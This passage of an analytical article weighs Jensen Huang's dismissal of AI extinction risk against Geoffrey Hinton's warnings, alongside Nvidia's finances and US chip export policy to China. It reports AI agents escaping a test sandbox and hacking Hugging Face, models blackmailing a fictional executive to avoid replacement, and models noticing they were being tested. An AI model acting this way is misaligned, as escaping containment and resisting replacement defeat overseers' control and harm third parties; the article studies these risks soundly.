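Trump did not offer to relax the limits on Nvidia's most valuable exports, even on the day he celebrated Huang's return. He told Javers that Huang could sell older chips, which he called "semi-obsolete", but that "the Blackwell and the various other things he wouldn't be allowed to do". Trump may regard Huang as a national treasure, but Huang still doesn't get to decide what Nvidia can sell to China. None of the dinners, calls or trips is evidence that Huang wrote any policy.

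### Other technology executives

Trump's treatment of Intel makes Huang's case look less exceptional. In August 2025 he demanded that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign immediately because of his business ties to China. Tan visited the White House four days later, and Trump praised him afterwards. By the end of the month the government had agreed to take a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel. The president had also threatened Nvidia and changed his tone after meeting Huang, although Nvidia did not give up shares. Trump seems to judge companies partly by how he gets on with the people who run them, which gives any executive a strong reason to visit him.

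Other technology executives have also met Trump. Sam Altman of OpenAI joined him the day after his inauguration in January 2025 to announce Stargate, a plan for up to $500 billion of data centres. Tim Cook of Apple gave him a glass plaque on a gold base in August 2025, the same day Trump announced that companies investing in the United States would be exempt from chip tariffs. Trump hosted Altman and the heads of Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft for dinner at the White House the following month.

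Elon Musk had more access than any of them. He spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election, mostly to help Trump, and then ran the cost-cutting programme DOGE from inside the government. Huang has never held a post like that. Musk's example also shows that being close to Trump does not always bring influence over him. In June 2025 Musk attacked Trump's main budget bill and the two men fell out in public, but Trump signed the bill a month later. They have since made peace.

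Huang stands out more for his warm, lasting friendship with Trump than for his access to him. He has also quarrelled with Trump in public less than Musk has. Nvidia sells chips to nearly all the other companies competing for Trump's favour, so they often share its interest in more data centres.

Altman and Musk disagreed with Huang in September 2026. Both could reach the president, and both had endorsed Amodei's proposal for a slowdown, but Trump took Huang's side within two days of the essay. Three months earlier, though, Trump had been considering government shares in AI companies, an idea that Altman had promoted and Huang doubted.

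## Why does Huang dismiss extinction warnings, and how does Hinton answer?

In March 2026, six months before Hinton warned about Huang's access to Trump, Huang was already complaining about AI "doomers", a common name for people who expect the technology to end in catastrophe. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing*, he discussed his frustration with these people, whose views resemble Hinton's, and with their influence in Washington.

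In July, Huang told Axios that Washington should stop letting "science fiction" about AI influence policy. He said it was "complete nonsense" that AI would end humanity or destroy half of American jobs. He wanted policymakers to consult more than "one or two" chief executives and not to restrict AI because of scenarios that had not happened. When Axios asked whether he feared that the administration might overcorrect, he said yes, so he evidently did not take its agreement for granted.

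Huang went further on CBS News in September, after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. He saw a "0% chance" of AI ending the world by 2030 and preferred existing laws to new AI regulation, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* (Revell, 2026). He wanted companies to develop AI "as fast as we can", in the words of the CBS News headline, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) contrasts this forecast with his advice only weeks earlier that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two statements are compatible, since the advice is for a company that has lost control of its product, and the forecast is that no company will lose control badly enough to end the world by 2030.

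Huang also questioned the motives of AI leaders who warn of doom. The headline of Hong (2026) quotes him as saying, "They must be doing it for ulterior reasons". He had given Axios a possible reason, which was that some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage". This could be true of a lab that wants to keep out smaller rivals, but Hinton has no lab to protect.

### "Don't ship the product"

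Huang made his fullest case on *The Ezra Klein Show*, a New York Times podcast, in an episode published on 23 September. Much of the conversation concerned an incident in which OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Huang saw two engineering problems in the incident. The first was containment, which requires testers to run agents in a sandbox, a closed-off environment from which a program can't reach other computers. The second was alignment, by which he meant that developers must forbid the software to use certain methods to pursue its goal.

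Huang concluded from this that a lab should not release a product it can't control, and that if the labs say there is no way to contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". He added that companies selling unsafe products face civil and possibly criminal liability. He also backed outside safety auditors, which more than 1,300 lab employees had asked for in a letter. Wallstreetcn's *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview, adds that he was not against regulation as such and considers safety part of technical progress. These positions and his earlier praise for Coxon show that he dismisses the risk of extinction but not all the risks of AI.

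Huang uses chip design as his model for AI safety work. He told Klein that Nvidia puts about 80 per cent of its effort into verification and 20 per cent into design, while most AI labs put 80 per cent into making models more capable. He expects the labs to reverse that balance and to use perhaps ten times as much computing power for evaluation.

The comparison is helpful but limited. A chip's circuits can't be repaired after manufacture, so engineers first simulate the design and check the results against a specification that gives the correct output for each operation. Developers of a language model have no such specification. They can try many thousands of requests, but they can't write down the right behaviour for every situation in which the model will be used. Some developers have also reported that models generated comments, in the middle of a test, that it was probably a test. This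 suggests that a model, unlike a chip, may behave differently when it is being tested. More testing would make AI safer, but it would give the labs less assurance than the same effort gives Nvidia.

Huang and the lab employees also disagreed about competition. The employees wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. Huang replied that no one is pushing the labs to ship untested products. He said it was new to him that the head of a company should want an exemption from antitrust and product liability rules before slowing down. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, which could include an agreement to delay new models. Huang is right that a company can hold back its own product if it thinks the product is dangerous. But if its rivals carry on, it loses business and the danger remains, which is why the employees wanted more than individual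 restraint. The threat of a lawsuit also can't deter much if no one would survive the feared accident to sue.

Huang thinks that nobody should release a system they can't control, and Hinton thinks that nobody knows how to keep control of a superintelligent one. If Hinton is right, Huang's rule would lead to a slowdown. They therefore disagree mainly about whether such a system is coming, and whether the labs can be trusted to notice in time and stop. When Klein pressed him on the second point, Huang answered that labs should not ship.

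### Hinton's argument

Hinton starts from the premise that AI will become more intelligent than people, perhaps within ten years, and then considers what it would want. According to Wallstreetcn, Huang regards AI as software with an objective given by people and no will of its own. Hinton's reasoning works even if Huang is right about that.

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton said that a smart AI would quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. These can arise without anyone programming a wish to survive or the system feeling one. For example, an AI agent asked to run a company's supply chain for a year can't finish the job if someone turns it off in March, so staying switched on is a means to that end. Money, computing power and access to other systems would also help with this task and almost any other.

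This step has some experimental support. In tests that Anthropic published in June 2025, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional executive who was about to replace them. The researchers had deliberately closed off most of the gentler options, so the tests show that models can reason their way to self-preservation, but provide little evidence of how often they would do so in ordinary use.

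Huang's answer would be to add blackmail to the list of forbidden methods. Hinton's concern is that a system more intelligent than its makers could find methods they hadn't thought to forbid. He told BBC radio in December 2024 that he knew of very few cases in which a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one. The only example he could think of was a baby and its mother, and he said evolution had put a lot of work into that. The same example gives him hope that if people can't dominate a superintelligence, they might still make one that cares about them as a mother does. In October 2026 he was still warning that humanity is "toast" otherwise, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026).

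This last step is the weakest. Less able people often direct more able ones, as when a hospital manager has the power to dismiss a brilliant surgeon. Hinton could reply that the gap between those two is tiny compared with the one he expects between people and AI, and that the manager has the support of the law and other people. But the animals in the rest of his comparison also evolved to compete with one another, whereas developers choose what they train an AI to do, though they may choose badly or fail to get what they wanted. Hinton's argument makes a loss of control plausible but doesn't show how likely it is.

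### Where 10 to 20 per cent comes from

Hinton has never presented the figure as a calculation. In the 2024 BBC interview he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent, up from his earlier estimate of 10. Earlier that year he told METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that he personally put the risk above 50 per cent but gave a lower number because other people thought it was smaller. In August 2026 he told CNN that estimates like his are a "wild guess", as Scribner (2026) points out in *Enough predictions*.

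Hinton's estimate, like Hubinger's, is a personal judgement, whereas an insurer can calculate accident rates from millions of drivers. When Klein raised the estimate, Huang said it was "not grounded on science" and that "just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific". Hinton has more or less conceded this. But governments often have to act on such judgements, for instance about whether a rival will start a war, because they can't wait for enough wars to measure how often they happen.

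A more serious problem is that sources attach the same figure to different outcomes. Scribner says Klein asked about a 10 to 20 per cent chance of societal collapse, while Constantin gives that range for the end of humanity. Collapse would leave survivors, so it ought to be more likely than extinction.

Hinton has also shortened his timeline. On the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September, he said he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and now in perhaps ten or less, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Business Insider. He still thought a 10 per cent chance of extinction was not unreasonable. A 10 per cent risk over ten years is about three times the annual risk of 10 per cent over thirty, yet his estimate has barely changed. He seems to use the number to mean "too likely to ignore, but far from certain".

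He also said on *Newsnight* that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, and that it would be silly to put it at only 1 per cent. These statements are hard to reconcile, because someone who can't estimate a probability can't easily rule out 1 per cent. Other informed people have given lower estimates than Hinton's, though still above zero. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and the median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38 per cent. In a large survey of AI researchers the following year, the median answer was 5 per cent for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Hinton is above the middle of the field, though not alone, but all these estimates predate the AI of 2026.

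### The radiologists

Constantin quotes Huang as saying of Hinton, "All of his predictions have been wrong". This can't be right, because Hinton spent decades predicting that neural networks would work, and Nvidia became enormous by selling the chips to run them. But Huang had a good example in mind. In 2016 Hinton told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that AI would read medical scans better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

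The ten years have passed, and hospitals still need radiologists. The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group that uses AI heavily in radiology, increased its radiology staff by 55 per cent between 2016 and 2025. Huang told Klein that AI had raised demand. According to Wallstreetcn, he distinguishes the purpose of a job from its tasks. Reading a scan is a task, and if AI makes it faster, a hospital can handle more patients, so it earns more and wants more radiologists. Radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures, which software that reads images can't do.

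In 2025 Hinton partly admitted the mistake, telling The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. In *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong*, an article on the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026) takes this admission as evidence that AI makes workers more productive without eliminating their jobs. One profession is weak evidence for that, but the admission confirms that the forecast failed.

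The case also supports Huang's claim that alarming predictions are "hurtful". He told Klein that such predictions could scare young people away from college by making them expect AI to take their jobs. If medical students had followed Hinton's advice in 2016, patients would now be waiting longer for scans. Huang offered no comparable evidence that fear of extinction keeps anyone out of college, and a harmful warning can still be correct. But a famous scientist's forecast can do harm even when it errs on the side of caution.

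Most of the reasons Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists' jobs was wrong don't apply to the argument about superintelligence. The number of radiologists depends on how many scans patients want, who may legally sign a report and whom patients can sue over a missed tumour. None of this affects whether people could switch off a system that resisted being switched off.

When Hinton made his prediction about radiology, he assumed that once a machine could do something in principle, the world would soon adapt to it, and he may be making the same assumption about an AI takeover. But his record is a reason to distrust his dates more than his reasoning. He was too early about radiology and, by his own account, too late about AI in general, since he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away.

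### A critic who doesn't sell chips

Huang earns money from fast AI development, but people without that financial interest also doubt the extinction claims. B. Ravindran heads the department of data science and AI and the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. In an interview with Warrier (2026), *'When You Say AI Is Going To End Humanity...'*, he said there was no "clean path from AI development to human extermination", and that anything that happens in the real world requires a long series of decisions. He wants governments to provide legal guardrails and clear rules on liability, and companies to build the technology that enforces them.

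Ravindran's objection is better than Huang's appeal to past predictions because it concerns how the catastrophe would come about. Each decision is a chance for someone to refuse. The objection also fits the radiology case, where hospitals, regulators and doctors could all keep a capable program from replacing the profession. Hinton replied on One Decision that a sufficiently persuasive AI could talk people into making the decisions it needs. A simpler reply is that companies are already handing more and more decisions to AI agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need anyone's approval. But breaking into a company's computers is a long way from killing everyone, and Hinton has not described the steps in between in much detail, though he mentioned on *Newsnight* cyberattacks and a deadly virus designed by AI.

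### What would it take to show zero, or 10 per cent?

Huang's zero and Hinton's 10 per cent are closer than they sound, because they cover different periods. If a 10 per cent risk were spread evenly over the next ten years, about 4 of the 10 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. Over thirty years, only about 1.4 points would. The early part of the risk would probably be even smaller, since Hinton expects the danger to grow as AI improves. The two men may therefore be only a few percentage points apart on the risk up to 2030, the one date Huang named. But Huang set no date when he told Axios that the end of humanity was "complete nonsense", and that claim does conflict with Hinton's estimate.

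Taken literally, zero is the more demanding claim. It means that extinction can't happen, so Huang would need to show either that no AI could be powerful enough by 2030 or that containment can't fail. The Hugging Face incident has already shown that containment can fail. He could still argue that AI depends on people to run its power stations and make its chips, so killing them would cut off its own supplies. That is a good reason to think extinction by 2030 is very unlikely, perhaps one chance in a thousand or less. He probably meant only that it is very unlikely. But a figure of 0% leaves no reason to ask whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone justifies some delay.

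To support 10 per cent, Hinton would have to break the catastrophe into steps and give evidence for each. For example, the chance might be 80 per cent that someone builds a superintelligence in the period, 50 per cent that it then tries to take control, and 25 per cent that it succeeds and humanity dies out. These invented numbers multiply to 10 per cent, but 50, 20 and 10 per cent would give 1 per cent. Neither set is absurd, and no experiment so far can show which is more accurate.

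The passing of time won't help much either. Huang told Klein that the doomers' "track record is literally horrible", but the world probably wouldn't have ended by now even if they were right. Suppose someone thinks the risk over the next decade is equally likely to be zero or 10 per cent. If the decade passes safely, their confidence in zero should rise only from 50 to about 53 per cent, because a safe decade was likely on both views. Evidence about the individual steps, such as how often AI systems escape their tests, would be far more useful.

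### Hinton's reply and the scientists' letter

Hinton answered Huang in the Guardian on 13 October. He said he had been pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said people wouldn't get on a bus if they heard it had a 10 per cent chance of crashing.

Hinton's bus analogy is a fair response to Huang's demand for science. People don't need a precise risk figure to refuse to board, and most would refuse even at 1 per cent, so the argument holds even if Hinton's number is ten times too high. But the analogy leaves out the benefits of AI. A bus passenger can wait for the next bus, while some patients can't wait for the medicines that AI might help to find. A passenger can also avoid the danger by deciding alone, whereas a country that chose not to develop AI would still be exposed to the risks of AI developed elsewhere, which is why Hinton keeps returning to international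 rules.

His claim not to be making specific predictions is only half true. In the same interview he gave a timeframe, saying that people were creating "alien beings" and had only "a couple of years" to adapt. By 20 November he was also predicting an AI "Chernobyl", according to Kennedy.

Hinton was more convincing on "science fiction". He told the Guardian that a few years ago people used that phrase to dismiss the idea of rogue AI agents that learn to talk to each other, "and it's all happened". He added that if AI takes over, "you don't get a second chance". Huang's confidence in engineering relies on engineers learning from failures, as they normally do, but they couldn't learn from one that left nobody alive to investigate it.

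The scientists' letter that Hinton signed that day was about accidents of that kind. About 400 researchers from 34 countries called on developers to isolate advanced models from outside networks at first and to accept independent oversight (Reuters, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). Their proposed international body would eventually open its register of serious incidents to the public. The signatories wanted organisations to adopt strict standards immediately, without waiting for governments. One of them, David Lie of the University of Toronto, said they drafted the letter because models were breaking containment during tests (Nichols, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026).

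Huang could agree with much of this. He too had said that testers must isolate their agents, and he had supported outside auditors. The letter's signatories differed with him over who should enforce the rules. They argued that voluntary commitments were not enough, a month after Nvidia and five AI developers had signed a White House accord that relied on them. An international body also had some official support. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had recently suggested a "technology stability board" to regulate the testing and release of models, Nichols reports. But the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, thought the EU's existing AI Act was enough to deal with rogue systems.

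Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for their work on neural networks, did not sign. Reuters reports his view that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not an existential risk. His view is close to Huang's, and his scientific record is comparable to Hinton's. But Hinton also fears an engineering failure, one that lets a more capable system escape. A public register would at least let both sides count how often containment fails and see whether failures become rarer as the engineering improves. Huang says the warnings lack this kind of evidence.

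## What would Nvidia lose if AI development slowed?

Huang's optimism about AI suits Nvidia's business, which he has led again since his reinstatement on 23 November. The company took in $115.8 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, and made a net profit of $65.3 billion. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion, or 93 per cent of revenue. The rest includes chips for personal computers and workstations. Nvidia's revenue for the whole financial year that ended in January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out, was about $27 billion.

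Huang owns roughly 3.5 per cent of Nvidia. At a valuation of $4 trillion, a 3.4 per cent drop like the one on 14 September costs him nearly $5 billion on paper.

### Customers and investments

A few buyers could cut Nvidia's sales sharply. Three direct customers provided 16, 15 and 13 per cent of its revenue in the half-year to July, about $78 billion in total, according to its quarterly filing of 26 August (Nvidia, 2026). Nvidia doesn't name them, and they may not be the companies that use the chips, because direct customers include server makers and distributors. The largest cloud and internet companies (hyperscalers) accounted for $60.1 billion of data-centre revenue in the latest quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of the company's November filing.

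A slowdown at American labs would threaten far more of Nvidia's current revenue than a complete ban on sales to China. Customers based in the United States provided 70 per cent of revenue in the half-year, those in Taiwan 22 per cent and those in China, including Hong Kong, 7 per cent, down from 15 per cent a year earlier. Taiwanese companies build many servers for foreign clients, and Nvidia's *Segment Information* attributes 76 per cent of their data-centre purchases in the last full year to end customers in the United States and Europe. Little of the remaining Chinese revenue comes from the chips that Washington restricts, and Nvidia's forecast for the current quarter assumes no sales of data-centre processors to China.

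Nvidia has also invested in its customers. The value of its shares in other companies grew from about $40 billion in January 2026 to $99 billion in July, and it had promised to invest another $25 billion, partly in AI developers. Gains on shares made up about a sixth of its pre-tax profit over those six months. In autumn 2025 it announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI and up to $10 billion in Anthropic, the two companies whose chief executives now favour a slowdown.

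Nvidia also supports some customers' borrowing. In August 2026 it guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's rent and power payments at a planned data-centre campus in Ohio, which will use almost exclusively Nvidia equipment. Under separate agreements worth $36 billion, smaller cloud companies buy Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia promises to rent any capacity they can't lease to others. These arrangements let Nvidia sell to companies that couldn't otherwise finance the purchases. In a slump, however, Nvidia could lose orders and also have to pay some of its customers' bills, although the Ohio guarantee takes effect only as the buildings open, from about 2028.

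### How a postponed training run becomes a lost sale

Suppose a lab plans to train its next model with five times the computing power of the last one. It needs a bigger cluster, so a cloud company agrees to build one, raises the money and orders the chips well in advance. If a law or an agreement between labs then delays the training run by a year, the lab doesn't need the cluster yet, and the cloud company may postpone its order.

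The lab may also keep its existing chips for longer. Nvidia brings out a faster generation about once a year, and customers hurry to buy it partly because they fear that a rival will get ahead of them. A slowdown that binds every lab would weaken this fear. Huang wrote in Nvidia's (2026) annual review for shareholders that software improvements extend the useful life of its older systems, which gives customers a reason to wait. But he also cited tests in which Blackwell systems produced up to 50 times as much output per megawatt as the previous generation. A data centre with a fixed power supply can therefore earn more by replacing its chips even if the models never improve, so some upgrades would go ahead anyway.

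Nvidia had more demand than it could fill in August, so the first cancelled orders might not reduce its revenue. Further cancellations would hurt more, because the company has committed to buying so much in advance. Its commitments to suppliers, mainly for memory and manufacturing capacity, rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July, and stood at $390 billion in the November filing, according to secwatch.observer. Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of these purchases. In early 2025, it took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 chips and components it no longer needed after new US rules cut off sales to China.

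### Slowdowns that would hardly affect sales

Inference, which means running a finished model to answer users, also takes chips. Huang told shareholders that it has overtaken training as the main use of AI computing. If labs had to test each new model for two more months before release, their data centres could spend those months running the tests and serving the previous model. The extra evaluation Huang recommends could even increase Nvidia's sales, because it takes computing power too.

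A legal limit on the size of training runs would do Nvidia more damage. Labs could still use their chips for inference and smaller experiments, but they would have less reason to build the huge clusters they are planning. The effect would depend heavily on how long customers expected the limit to last. A cloud company with a half-built data centre would probably finish it during a six-month pause, but might never start the next one if it thought the limit was permanent.

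A long slowdown could eventually reduce the growth of inference as well. In his letter to shareholders, Huang described a loop in which more capable models do more useful work, so people use them more, and the extra demand pays for chips that make the models even more capable. By that account, several years without better models would weaken one part of the loop. Demand could keep growing for some time if businesses were still finding uses for existing models, but nobody knows for how long.

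### Two years at half the growth

Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the financial year to January 2026 was $194 billion, 68 per cent more than the year before. As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose this revenue grows for two more years either at that rate or, because of a slowdown, at half that rate.

| Data-centre revenue, $ billion (rounded) | 68% growth | 34% growth | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
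| Starting year | 194 | 194 | 0 |
| First year | 326 | 260 | 66 |
| Second year | 548 | 348 | 199 |
| Total for the two years | 873 | 608 | 265 |

In the slowdown, Nvidia would sell $265 billion less over the two years. It made a net profit of $120.1 billion on revenue of $215.9 billion in its last full year. At the same profit margin, it would lose about $147 billion in profit. Nvidia could still prosper, because its data-centre revenue would grow by 80 per cent in two years, but Huang would have a very large financial reason to oppose the slowdown.

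The assumption that growth halves is arbitrary. A few months of extra testing might not affect growth, while a long ban on large training runs could stop it. The 68 per cent figure is also out of date. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the current quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). If data centres provide their usual share, they will bring in about $390 billion this financial year, double last year's figure. Halving growth from that higher base would cost Nvidia roughly twice as many dollars.

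### Does the money make Huang unreliable?

Even a financial interest this large doesn't make Huang's claims false. If he tells Trump that labs can contain their models with ordinary engineering, outside auditors could test the claim by checking how often containment fails. His optimism may also have led to the money, since people who expect a technology to do well are more likely to build a company around it.

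Huang also has an interest in public trust. Nvidia has guaranteed 20-year leases in Ohio, and it needs people to keep accepting AI for at least that long. A disaster that the public blamed on AI could lead to much harsher laws than the labs are now proposing. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, for example, regulation of American nuclear power tightened and public support for it fell. Nvidia therefore benefits if labs stop their agents from breaking out and attacking other companies.

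This is a good answer where accidents are small enough for the industry to survive and take the blame. It is less reassuring about the risk that worries Hinton. Nvidia would bear the full cost of sales lost in a slowdown, probably within a few years, but only a tiny part of the harm from a catastrophe that affected everyone. A company in this position has a reason to take containment failures seriously and extinction lightly, which is roughly what Huang does. However, his position is also consistent with simply finding the argument for extinction weak, as an engineer with no shares in Nvidia could.

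Huang's advice that labs should pace themselves, or even shut if they can't contain their experiments, is better evidence of sincerity because it goes against his interest. If a frontier lab closed, Nvidia would lose a customer and perhaps an investment. The advice deserves some weight, but it commits him to little because it applies only to labs that can't control their systems, and he thinks good engineering can keep those systems under control.

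### The labs' interests

The frontier labs that ask for rules have commercial interests too. Critics suspect them of wanting protection from competitors, and they have a point about licences and compulsory audits, because a large company can spread the cost over much more revenue than a small one. A coordinated slowdown might also save the labs money. Each buys more computing power partly because the others do, so an agreement to postpone the next round of training would let them all spend less while still selling their existing models. Nvidia would lose much of what they saved. Huang would have a fair complaint if safety were only a pretext for such an agreement.

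The labs' defenders can reply that a slowdown would also hurt the leaders by delaying the products they hope to make money from. Lawmakers can exempt small companies too, as California did when it applied its safety rules only to the largest developers. Such an exemption protects start-ups, but not a company that is large enough to fall under the rules and still trying to catch up.

Rules could be especially hard on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A developer can't recall such a model or monitor everyone who uses it, so a law requiring either would effectively ban its release. Nvidia publishes its own open-weight models and believes that their popularity increases demand for its chips. In August, it warned investors that restrictions on its support for other developers' models could have a material effect on its business. Its November filing also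 announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, a leading distributor of open-weight models, according to secwatch.observer. So when Huang complains that some companies want rules "to their advantage", he is also defending Nvidia's commercial interests.

Nvidia has much more to lose from weaker chip sales than it might gain from regulation of AI labs. Critics suspect the labs of wanting rules that would protect them from competition, and such rules might raise the value of any shares Nvidia held in OpenAI and Anthropic. But Nvidia made $117 billion in operating profit in the half-year to July, almost five times its gains on all its shareholdings.

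Ignoring everyone with money at stake, including Huang, Amodei and Altman, would not settle whether AI should slow down, because Hinton and Ravindran would still disagree about whether the danger is real. But Trump could at least ask people who sell neither chips nor models to check what Huang tells him.

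## Has US policy on chips and China followed Huang's advice?

Huang has lobbied most openly for the right to sell AI chips to China, so the US export decisions since 2025 are the best-documented test of his influence. They test Hinton's warning only indirectly, because export controls slow AI mainly in China.

In 2022, the Biden administration began requiring licences to export powerful AI chips to China. The effect of this requirement depends on how officials treat applications. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse nearly all of them, which makes the requirement almost a ban, while under "case-by-case review" they consider each one against a list of conditions.

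Nvidia's first success under Trump was over a global rule on chip exports, the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, days before leaving office, and Nvidia immediately attacked it. The rule would have divided countries into tiers and limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy. In May, amid protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Huang wanted this outcome, but so did Microsoft, Oracle and several foreign governments, so the decision is weak evidence of his personal influence.

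### The H20 in 2025

In early April 2025, when Huang dined at Mar-a-Lago, the administration was preparing to restrict the H20, Nvidia's weakened chip for China. On 9 April NPR reported that the White House had dropped the plan after the dinner, which made the dinner look like a clear case of influence. But that same day, officials told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China.

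At a trade show in Taipei in May, Huang publicly called the export controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to 50. He met Trump at the White House on 10 July, and four days later Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. Becher notes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the reversal took three months. *How Jensen Huang’s Nvidia return could deepen US rift* (2026) also places the decision after the meeting, but does not claim that the meeting caused it.

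John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, objected to the decision, as did a group of national security specialists that included Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. Lutnick defended it on CNBC by saying that Chinese developers should "get addicted to the American technology stack". This was a blunter version of Huang's argument, and it is better evidence of his influence than the timing, because it shows that Trump's officials had adopted his reasoning as well as his conclusion. But Sacks, the White House adviser, was making the same argument, and Lutnick also linked the H20 to a trade deal over Chinese magnets.

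### A share for the government

Trump told reporters in August 2025 that he had asked Huang for 20 per cent of the revenue from H20 sales in China in return for the licences, and that Huang had bargained him down to 15 per cent. Nvidia's rival AMD accepted the same rate for a similar chip. If Trump's account is accurate, Huang changed a presidential decision, though only by five percentage points.

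Lawyers questioned whether the government could take the money. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the law on export controls forbids fees for licence applications. Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a regulation implementing the arrangement.

The dispute turned out to involve little money. Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the three months to October 2025. The government's 15 per cent share would have been about $7.5 million.

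### The H200

The H200 is a much bigger concession than the H20, because it is between six and seven times as powerful by the performance measure in the export rules. On 3 December 2025, Huang was in Washington, where he met Trump and spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank. According to the transcript, CSIS's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), he joked that Nvidia was probably the first company in history that both sides had banned. He said he wanted to compete in China because "we can't concede the market to them".

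Five days later Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 per cent of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, moved the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review, subject to security and supply conditions, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Because taxing exports is banned, the government collected its share by having Nvidia send the chips through the United States and charging an import tariff.

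Journalists disagree about how much credit Huang deserves. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes the arrangement as one that Huang and Trump brokered. Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* reports only that Huang's relationship with the administration "has coincided with" policy wins for Nvidia. ABC News places the easing after Trump's October 2025 summit with Xi, where the two presidents discussed Chinese purchases of American chips. The timing is consistent with either Huang's influence or the summit as the cause.

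The Commerce Department seems to have wanted the sales to happen. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads its Bureau of Industry and Security, pressed his staff to approve H200 licences faster, according to three people who spoke to The Information (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). But few chips had shipped by the summer. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Kessler told Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports". The number of licensed buyers was still growing, according to Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China* (2026).

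By then the obstacle was the Chinese government, which let in the first H200s in August, for ByteDance and Tencent, and examined each import separately. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most of these had to stay outside mainland China.

Huang had won permission from Washington to sell chips to China, but Beijing restricted the trade. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips there in the three months to October, about 2 per cent of its data-centre revenue. Kress announced a halt to the sales on 17 November, five days after Huang's resignation, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

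### Blackwell

Trump has never allowed the sale to China of Blackwell chips, which are a generation ahead of the H200. In August 2025 he said he might accept a weakened version, and before his October summit with Xi he said he expected to discuss Blackwell. He did not raise it, and afterwards said the United States would keep the most advanced chips for itself.

That November, The Wall Street Journal reported that Huang had pressed Trump to allow Blackwell sales to China and that senior advisers, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio, had talked the president out of it. Lutnick was among those opposed, although he had defended selling the H20. If the report is right, Trump listened to Huang but followed his advisers. Huang said soon afterwards that he still hoped to sell Blackwell in China one day.

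Trump's position has not changed since. In the CNBC interview about Huang's return, he said that rivals could copy most products quickly but not Blackwell, which he thought was at least a few years ahead (*Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO*). He appears willing to let China buy chips that America has already surpassed.

The ban on Blackwell has not kept the chips away from Chinese developers. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on them. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export-control lawyer, suggests that the training may have happened in data centres outside China. Smuggling is another route. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

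### Congress and the GAIN AI Act

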